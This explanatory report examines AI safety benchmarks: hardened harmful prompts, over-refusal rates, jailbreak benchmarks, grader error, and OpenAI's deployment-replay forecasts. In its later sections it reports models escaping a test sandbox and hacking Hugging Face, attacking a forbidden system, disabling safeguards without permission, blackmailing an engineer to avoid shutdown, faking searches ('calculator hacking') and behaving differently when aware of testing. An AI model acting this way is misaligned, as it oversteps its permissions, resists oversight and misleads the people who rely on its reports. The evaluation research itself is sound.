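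Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts for each of 14 policy areas, then rewrote them to try to make both halves of its test harder. It made the harmful requests less explicit about their purpose and added long justifications to the harmless ones. For example, a question about how psychologists measure unconscious bias became one from a graduate student describing a thesis.

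Opus 4.6 scored 99.18% on the harder harmful requests, which are only in English. That score isn't directly comparable with its 99.64% on the easier requests, which covers seven languages, so the table uses English scores for both sets.

| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary | Unsafe answers, harder | Harmless requests refused, ordinary | Harmless requests refused, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.82% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
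| Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.72% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.00% | 1.38% | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.40% | 1.60% | 0.04% | 8.50% |

Hardening the harmful requests achieved almost nothing. The four models kept their order, and the gap between the best and the worst stayed at 0.88 points. Opus 4.5's small lead over Opus 4.6 on the harder set is statistically significant only because there were 70,000 prompts. Anthropic's staff read answers from both models and found no meaningful difference in safety.

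Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.6 on the ordinary set but more on the harder set. Anthropic traced this reversal to the long justifications in the harder requests, which Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat as signs of attempted manipulation. Which model refuses fewer legitimate users therefore depends on how often those users include long justifications. On these figures, Sonnet 4.5 would do better only if fewer than about 1 in 27 harmless but sensitive requests included one. The true threshold is probably even lower, because only the ordinary set includes questions about explosives, which Opus 4.6 treats with extra caution.

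### Choosing prompts that earlier models failed

OpenAI made its test harder mainly through its choice of cases. Its Production Benchmarks consist of conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use, and the company built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. These benchmarks distinguish models more clearly than the standard set does. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the two gpt-oss models are generally within a point or two of o4-mini on the standard set but tend to do significantly better than o4-mini on the harder one.

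The GPT-5.6 card gives Production Benchmark scores for seven models, and some of the differences are probably noise. The extremism scores are 100%, 98.1%, 96.2% and 92.5%, which match zero, one, two and four failures on 53 prompts. If the set is that small, GPT-5.6 Sol trails the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra by one prompt. The gore scores fit a set of 65 prompts, but they range from 87.7% for GPT-5.2 to 58.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and a gap of 19 prompts is too big to be luck.

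Selection also brings back the problem of the adversary model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of attack prompts, written by other models that were instructed to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these prompts than Astra did, which OpenAI says it expected because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models. Part of Astra's lead therefore comes from how the prompts were made. Half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate Astra's training data. This helps show that Astra didn't just learn to refuse one attacker's style of prompt, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

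### Allowing repeated attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can simply try again. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for independent attempts that each succeed with probability p:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. Two models that fail 0.1% and 1% of the time look nearly identical when tested with a single attempt per request, staying safe on 99.9% and 99% of requests. If the test allows 100 attempts per request, they stay safe on about 90% and 37%.

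Repeating each request can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model A always gives an unsafe answer to 2% of requests and never to the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of failing on every request. A looks worse after one attempt per request. After 100 attempts, A has failed on the same 2% of requests, but B has failed at least once on about 63%. Both rankings are correct, so before choosing the number of attempts, an evaluator has to decide whether the failure rate on a single attempt matters more than the share of requests that eventually produce a failure.

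In March 2026, OpenAI replaced an older test of this kind with one in which the attacker converses with the model and adjusts its approach based on the replies. The company reports results by the number of attempts, and a model passes at n attempts only if it stays safe in all of them. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that the grader must also be reliable across all those attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model would fail a 100-attempt test 63% of the time.

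### The MLCommons benchmark

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measure how much jailbreaks weaken a model by testing it twice, with a set of plain harmful requests and with rewritten versions of the same requests. MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The result is called the resilience gap:

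resilience gap = safe answers to plain requests (%) − safe answers to rewritten requests (%)

The team started with about 12,000 prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons's existing safety benchmark, and ran them on 12 models. They kept only prompts that at least two models answered unsafely, preferring those that most of the others answered safely. From the top 75 prompts in each of 11 harm categories, two people picked 24 that were short, clear and easy to rewrite, which left 264 plain requests. The team then applied 12 published attack techniques and tested eight open-weight models. They later excluded one technique because the grader couldn't handle it.

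Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% on the jailbreaks, an average gap of 7.57 points. Nearly all of the increase came from the three smaller models, whose average gap was about 21 points. If the overall average weights every model equally, the average gap for the five larger models must be slightly below zero. Three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

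Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps. A model may fail to understand a heavily rewritten prompt, or it may recognise the attack and refuse because of its form. The grader may also miss an unsafe answer in an unusual format. The way they chose the requests could be another cause, because they included only plain requests whose original wording had drawn unsafe answers from at least two models. Rewriting may remove whatever in that wording led to those answers. With 264 plain requests per model and a failure rate near 11%, one standard error is about two points, so GPT-OSS 120B's gap of 3.3 points could also be due to chance.

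Jailbreaks also changed which kinds of harm looked worst.

| Category | Plain requests | With jailbreaks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

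Across all 11 categories, the two orderings have a Spearman correlation of only about 0.5. Maple and colleagues point out that safety scores can fall furthest in the categories with the most refusals when an attack gets round those refusals. A developer who looked only at the plain results would see three unsafe answers out of 192 on violent crimes and probably work on something else.

### Why the baseline uses an outside standard

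Other jailbreak benchmarks also test plain requests, but Maple and colleagues found none that judges the answers by a standard from a separate safety benchmark. Each study uses its own definition of harm, so its baseline can't be compared with the same model's results elsewhere. The measured damage is also only as credible as that definition. Researchers with a very broad definition could report a lot of damage from answers that few people would call dangerous.

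The MLCommons benchmark uses the AILuminate standard for both halves of the test. The grader gives each answer 0 to 2 points for treating the harmful act as acceptable, and 0 to 2 for giving practical help with it. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it still counts as unsafe.

The benchmark shares AILuminate's definition of harm, but its scores can't be compared with AILuminate's. Its 264 requests were hand-picked from ones that some models failed, so the 11.08% failure rate is weak evidence of how a model would do on all of AILuminate. At least 2 of the 12 screening models (17%) failed each request, yet the final eight models failed only 11% of the time. The final eight may be safer, but some requests probably got in by chance or through grading mistakes.

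The grader passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones in a set of 859 human-labelled answers to jailbreak prompts. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. A grader that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report at least that share of all answers as unsafe, even if every model were perfect, but the reported figure under attack is 18.65%. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge than most, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the scores.

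Maple and colleagues think the grader is consistent enough to compare models, because the same grader scores all of them. They add that its errors may differ between models and attacks, and so may not cancel out in a comparison.

### When the grader decides the ranking

Nguyen and colleagues show how much results can depend on the grader. They ran eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and graded the answers in three ways. The first method counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrases. The second used a trained classifier. The third used a larger language model to assess whether the answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

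Of the eight attack families, the one based on translation had the highest success rate under the phrase check (96.0%) and the lowest under the language-model grader (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

The number of attempts also mattered. One attack had a success rate of 64% and another 32% when the first could draw up to 25 answers per request and the second only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five, the first attack's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. They also cut the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

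In another experiment, the researchers used no attack. They sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, 100 times in its original wording. The phrase check counted at least one success for every request. The language-model grader counted one for half of them, and a rough reading by one of the researchers put the share at 42%. Some of the other "successes" were incoherent text. But even 42% is a lot for a model that had given no unsafe answers when asked once. If all the requests were equally risky, a failure rate of 0.7% per answer would be enough for about half of them to succeed at least once in 100 tries.

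These reversals concern attacks. Nguyen and colleagues report that they found none in the overall order of the models, which is the same under all three graders when each model's results are averaged over the eight attacks.

| Model | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2-7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

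That is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to compare models, but these three are far apart. Qwen3 and Llama 2 differ by only three points under the classifier, but by 29 under the phrase check. Leading models often differ by less than a point. If a grader wrongly flagged 2% of one model's safe answers and 0.5% of another's, those errors could easily determine which model ranked higher, and they might come only from a chattier style of refusing.

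The choice of attacks can change how models rank, even when the grader stays the same. Under the language-model grader, one attack succeeded 50% of the time against Qwen3 and 32% against Vicuna. Another succeeded 4% of the time against Qwen3 and 64% against Vicuna. A benchmark built mostly from attacks like the first would rank Vicuna as safer.

### Two purposes

Finding the worst that a determined attacker could get out of a model requires a different test from estimating how often ordinary users will encounter harm.

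To find the worst case, an evaluator should let the attacker adapt to each model and try many times, then report the most successful attack instead of the average. Rewriting and repetition both suit this purpose. A fixed list of prompts that earlier models failed is less suitable because real attackers will look for new weaknesses, but it is useful for checking that old ones haven't come back. The MLCommons gap is an average over 11 known techniques, each used in a single message, so it doesn't measure the worst case either. Attacks based on role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for several other categories, and an attacker who could try them all would soon settle on the ones that work best.

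Estimating harm in ordinary use requires a representative sample of real requests, in which common requests appear as often as they do in practice. Selecting only the prompts that models fail removes this information about frequency. Rewriting prompts helps only if users write that way, and many students may well include a long explanation with a request. Repeating prompts is relevant because a popular chatbot answers similar requests millions of times, but the test should then measure the share of all answers that are unsafe, rather than the share of requests that produced at least one unsafe answer.

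OpenAI now reports failure rates on hard prompts alongside forecasts for ordinary use. For the GPT-5.6 card, it took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and graded the results. It forecast that about 0.07% of answers in ordinary use would break its rules on sexual content. Sol failed on 5.2% of the hard prompts in that category, a rate about 75 times as high. OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard prompts don't represent average use.

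How much each figure matters depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the shift towards measuring ordinary use and doesn't much mind if someone can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as they are rare in practice. But if someone tries to get instructions that could help build a weapon, a single successful attempt may be too many, and an average over millions of harmless conversations would hide it.

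## Whether hard safety prompts forecast misbehaviour after release

A developer that keeps grading its models' replies after release can check whether its safety tests predicted how they behaved. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for four models in the GPT-5 series, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used the hard prompts from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which they call Challenging Prompts. These are real users' prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

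OpenAI's researchers compared these prompts with deployment simulation, a method of replaying past conversations that OpenAI later used for its GPT-5.6 forecasts. OpenAI was judging its own new method against its older one, using private conversations that outsiders can't examine. But for GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, the researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and scoring rules before looking at the outcomes.

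### How the replay works

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a grader, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, label each reply for every kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

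Because the sample is representative, the forecast needs no conversion. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. Hard prompts exist for only nine of the harmful-content kinds and none of the others, so the study can't show how well hard prompts forecast dishonesty.

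The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts in March 2026, improved the replay after the model's release, and froze new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The outcome here is a grader's label, which isn't the same as harm to a person. If the grader consistently mistakes a kind of harmless reply for harassment, both the forecast and the measured rate rise, so the forecast still looks accurate. The data also leave out business customers, developers who use the models through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files.

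### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with the new model. If GPT-5.2 fails more of the hard prompts about hate than GPT-5.1 did, the forecast is that hateful replies will become more common. The table shows four of the nine categories, with rates in use given per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
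|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, hard prompts failed | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Hate, rate in use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing, hard prompts failed | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Violent wrongdoing, rate in use | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm, hard prompts failed | 5.1% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Self-harm, rate in use | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism, hard prompts failed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
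| Extremism, rate in use | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Nine categories across three successive releases give 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of those 13 (54%), about the rate expected by chance. The replay predicted it correctly in 12 (92%).

The methods differ on only five cases, and three of those concern extremism. Every model passed all the extremism prompts, so the hard prompts predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues count as a miss. That is reasonable for a developer who needed a warning. But the prompts missed these changes because they were too easy to reveal differences between the models, which is a different fault from predicting a change in the wrong direction. Excluding these ties, the hard prompts got 7 of 10 right and the replay got 9, and the two remaining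 disagreements both concern violent wrongdoing. For the 14 smaller changes, the hard prompts got 9 right and the replay got 8.

The same data can also be used to check whether hard prompts rank the models correctly. The four models form six pairs in each category, or 54 in all. Based on the published rates, the hard prompts put 29 pairs in the same order as real use and 17 in the opposite order, and the other 8 were ties. For violent wrongdoing, they reversed five of the six pairs. GPT-5 failed the fewest hard prompts in that category but had the highest rate in real use. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, but a developer couldn't have relied on the hard prompts' ranking.

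One possible reason is that the hard prompts mainly measure how readily a model goes along with questionable requests of any kind. GPT-5.1 did worse on them than GPT-5 in all eight categories that weren't tied, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 in all eight. In real use, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of misbehaviour rose in four of those categories and fell in the other four.

### From a hard-prompt score to a rate

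As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate on hard prompts is far too high to use directly as an estimate of how often a misbehaviour will occur after release, and no single correction works for every category. For GPT-5.4, the hard-prompt rate was about 60 times the rate after release for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence.

Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line for each category:

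log q = α log x + β

Here x is the share of hard prompts that a model failed, q is its rate of misbehaviour in use, and α and β come from the three earlier models. Putting GPT-5.4's x into the equation gives the forecast of its q. Because zero has no logarithm, K failures in N prompts are counted as a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1).

For non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, the three earlier models failed 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the hard prompts, and their failure rates in use were 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 per 100,000. These points give a slope α of about 0.8, so halving the failures on the hard prompts should cut the rate in use by a little over 40%. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts, and the equation forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4, about 16 times as high.

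For sexual content, the fitted slope is about −1. Among the three earlier models, those that failed more hard prompts misbehaved less often in use. GPT-5.4 failed more hard prompts than GPT-5.2, so the equation forecast a fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, while the simple comparison of scores forecast a rise. The actual rate rose to 110.2. The slope for violent wrongdoing is also negative. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so the conversion caused part of these errors.

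The table shows the forecasts for GPT-5.4 in all nine categories, along with a naive forecast that each rate would be the same as for GPT-5.2.

| Category | Measured in use | Replay | Hard prompts | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
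| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content with minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The replay came closer than the hard prompts in six categories out of nine. To test whether this could be luck, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the outcome. If the grader flags K replies out of N, the score is

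−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. They averaged the difference between the two methods over the nine categories, then recalculated it with every possible combination of signs. Of the 512 combinations, 24 favoured the replay at least as much as the real result did, which gives p = 0.047.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. The same test gave p = 0.135 for the March forecasts and p = 0.006 for the improved April ones. The team then found a mistake in how it had calculated the hard-prompt forecasts, and fixing it made those forecasts stronger. Because the fix came after the outcomes were known, Williams and colleagues say the final result shouldn't count as confirmatory. Nearly all the replay's advantage comes from three categories: sexual content, where the slope was negative, and non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, where GPT-5.4 had failed no hard prompts.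 A more cautious conversion of those zeros could have avoided the worst errors.

### The forecast that nothing changes

Assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2 was more accurate than the hard-prompt forecast in five of the nine categories, and the hard-prompt forecast was only slightly more accurate in the few where it did better. A developer using this conversion would therefore have done better to ignore the hard prompts and assume no change.

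The replay didn't clearly beat a forecast of no change either. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that it did better on large changes, where it was closer in 8 of the 11 cases in which the rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5. But selecting cases where the rate changed puts a forecast of no change at an obvious disadvantage, and nobody knows before release which cases those will be.

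Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the replay's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, compared with about 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

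OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the replay's median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

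To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replayed rates should have matched those in actual use, but for the worst categories they didn't. The errors therefore came mostly from the replay software, which didn't reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT closely enough, and much less from changes in what people asked. Without the software problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it thinks was the main cause, but improvements don't help every forecast. The harassment forecast it published in March was equivalent to 46.6 per 100,000, and the improved version lowered it to 36.5, further from the measured 63.4.

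Misbehaviour rates also changed over time. They often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions after release. Even a perfect test of the model alone would miss some of this variation.

Unlike hard prompts collected from past failures, replayed conversations can reveal new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search through replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release.

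### Does the model know it is being tested?

Hard tests often look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test, and for thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored.

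| | Real use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasons that this is a safety test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (safety tests only) |
| Reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures. The first row exaggerates the problem, since a model can recognise a test without acting differently. The copy seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The third row is more worrying for safety tests, where the figures were 62% to 76%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already affected safety test results.

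A more likely reason the Challenging Prompts forecast badly is that OpenAI chose prompts that older models had failed, so the test reflects those models' weaknesses and not how common each situation is. Models' awareness of being tested probably isn't the cause. The prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says its tests drawn from real use don't have that problem. The conventional tests in the table were coding tasks, mathematics questions and staged scenarios, and the researchers didn't measure awareness on the Challenging Prompts.

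Awareness matters more for staged scenarios. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a locked-down test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company's platform. OpenAI then built a test around similar tasks, in which a model must break into a computer system to retrieve hidden text. It chose the hardest tasks and planted a second copy of the text in a system the model had no permission to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

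OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a safeguard without permission, in 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). The problem therefore disappeared on the hard test but fell by only about half in the replay. The two tests measure different behaviour, and neither counts failures in actual use, but a developer who looked only at the hard test would expect too large an improvement.

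Models also show some awareness in replays of such agents. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so awareness that the models put into words doesn't explain the improvement, though unspoken awareness could still play a part. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra, found spoken awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model was allowed to reason. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

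### Rare and severe failures

The best argument for hard tests is that they can reveal failures that a sample of ordinary conversations would miss. Suppose a model gives usable help with a weapon once in every ten million conversations. Replaying one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including such a failure, yet a service with a billion conversations a day would have 100 of them daily. OpenAI says its replays are practical only for failures that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages, and that they complement attacks by human testers and other targeted tests.

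The poor forecasts for harassment or sexual content don't undermine this defence, because those failures are common enough to measure. But the study doesn't support it either, because a forecast about an event too rare to appear in the sample is hard to check. For such rare events, a hard test is better judged by whether it finds dangerous failures at all than by how well it predicts their frequency.

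As a compromise, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a filter marks 1% of conversations as risky, and nearly all severe failures happen in that 1%. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations overall then occurs about once in 100,000 risky ones. Replaying a million risky conversations would turn up about ten such failures, and dividing the observed rate by 100 would give the overall rate. This works because the evaluator knows what share of all conversations the risky ones make up. Nobody knows that share for the Challenging Prompts, so the researchers had to estimate a conversion from past models.

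Hard tests can also help developers fix failures they have already seen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model got around security restrictions in ways the existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and built hard tests from these incidents. It reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. But it gives no figures, and it also added a new monitoring system before restoring access, so it is hard to tell how much of the later safety came from the model itself.

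### When developers train on a hard test

A hard test can stop predicting anything else once developers train a model to pass it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with three staged tests that tempt a model to misbehave. One tests whether a model working through a company's email will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The other two tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

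Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

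This training didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call the training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice had a different result. These conversations bear little resemblance to the tests, because the user has to make the decision and the assistant takes no action. This training lowered the rate on the three tests just as much with about 1/28 of the data, and the model also did better on the audits. Two versions of a model could therefore both score about 1% on the tests but behave differently elsewhere.

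This also happened with released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't train on them and scored zero. Although the two models scored almost the same on the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

The audits are tests too, so the study doesn't show how often either model misbehaves with real users, but it does show that a hard-test score is difficult to interpret without knowing what the model trained on. For example, GPT-5.4 stopped failing the hard prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, while its rate of misbehaviour in use fell by only about 14%. Training on similar prompts could explain the difference, but so could a small set of prompts.

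### Other comparisons from 2026

A brief search found no other 2026 study that compares hard safety scores with counts of incidents after release. Outside researchers can attempt a rough version of OpenAI's forecasts with public data. Williams and colleagues did this by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations, and were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. The old conversations therefore contained some information about present misbehaviour, but WildChat's users were also talking to OpenAI's models, so the dataset may work less well for forecasting other companies' models.

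Most other work compares safety tests with one another. Wang, Han and Shang (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three tests for AI agents ranked the same 18 models differently, so at most one of those rankings can match how the models rank in any particular use. Two of the tests had a rank correlation of −0.64 when only seven models were compared, but +0.02 with all 18. Comparisons of four or five models, including OpenAI's four, could easily mislead in the same way.

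One of the tests, R-Judge, measures whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe behaviour to some extent. The closest agreement, 0.72, was between AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, and a separate jailbreak test. Because both measure compliance with harmful requests, Wang and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that the two tests measure the same thing, not as evidence of safety in general.

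Two broader reviews reach similar conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour, citing error-prone models that scored close to more reliable ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which covers 210 safety benchmarks, warns against treating refusal rates as real-world outcomes, since halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does. The same caution applies to OpenAI's measured rates, because a flagged reply that might briefly offend someone and one that might help a person commit a crime each add one to the count for their category.

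## Checking a hardened test against real outcomes

To find out whether a hardened test predicts real-world failures, an evaluator has to record failures outside the test and compare them with the test results.

1. Choose the real outcome before running the test. A warehouse might choose the share of grasps, over one month, in which a worker has to step in.
2. Measure several systems on both the test and the outcome, with matching tasks where possible.
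3. Compare the two rankings, then the two failure profiles.
4. Repeat the comparison with systems that played no part in building or adjusting the test.

An evaluator who collects five outcomes and then looks for agreement with the test will often find some by luck. OpenAI's researchers guarded against this by registering their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it behaved in use.

The robot-arm study in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* is a good example to follow for steps 2 and 3, because it matched nine tasks in simulation and reality and compared failure profiles as well as rankings. To test how exact the matching has to be, the researchers replaced a simulated banana in the worst-matched task with five other objects, such as a carrot and a hotdog. This changed the models' success rates but not their ranking. This result from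 one task suggests that small mismatches in the objects needn't invalidate a comparison.

The comparison should include the original, saturated test as well. If both versions predict the outcome equally well, hardening has added nothing.

### How little a few systems can prove

After Kadian and colleagues adjusted their simulator, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.844 over nine navigation agents. Fisher's method gives a 95% interval for a correlation like this:

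1. Convert r to a scale on which its random error is roughly normal: z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.844/0.156) ≈ 1.235.
2. Calculate the standard error on that scale: 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√6 ≈ 0.408.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors each way: 1.235 ± 0.800, or 0.435 to 2.035.
4. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), which gives 0.41 to 0.97.

The results from nine agents are consistent with a true correlation of either 0.97 or 0.41. At 0.97, a developer could compare agents almost entirely in the simulator, but at 0.41, simulated success would account for only 17% of the variation in real success. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the method treats the agents as unrelated when they came in three groups that each shared a type of sensor.

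The interval shrinks slowly as the number of systems grows:

| Systems | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.844 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.15 to 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.64 to 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.74 to 0.91 |

Rank correlations have the same problem. Of the 120 possible orderings of five systems, 14 have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with the real ordering, so a random ordering would reach 0.7 about 12% of the time. Only 5 orderings reach 0.9. In the robot-arm study, five of the 11 correlations are 0.7 or above, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. The simulators therefore probably carry some information about real performance, although the 11 correlations aren't independent and no single one proves much.

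Comparing only three systems gives almost no evidence of whether a test predicts real outcomes. *DREAM* (2026) compares three robot controllers on two tasks, on a real robot and in a simulated reconstruction of the scene, and reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with no pair in the wrong order. The reconstruction may well be good, but these results can't establish that, because a random ordering of three systems is correct one time in six, and three points of pure noise reach a correlation of 0.98 about 6% of the time. Fisher's method can't produce a confidence interval for three systems, because it divides by √(n − 3), which is zero.

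### Why nearly equal systems look unpredictable

Real outcomes also have measurement error. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, reports that with 10 runs of a single task, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, and that reducing this to 10 points takes about 100 runs. The same arithmetic applies to physical robots, where each run costs far more.

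This error lowers the correlation even when the test is perfect. If the test's own scores are precise, then approximately

measured correlation = true correlation × √[V / (V + E)]

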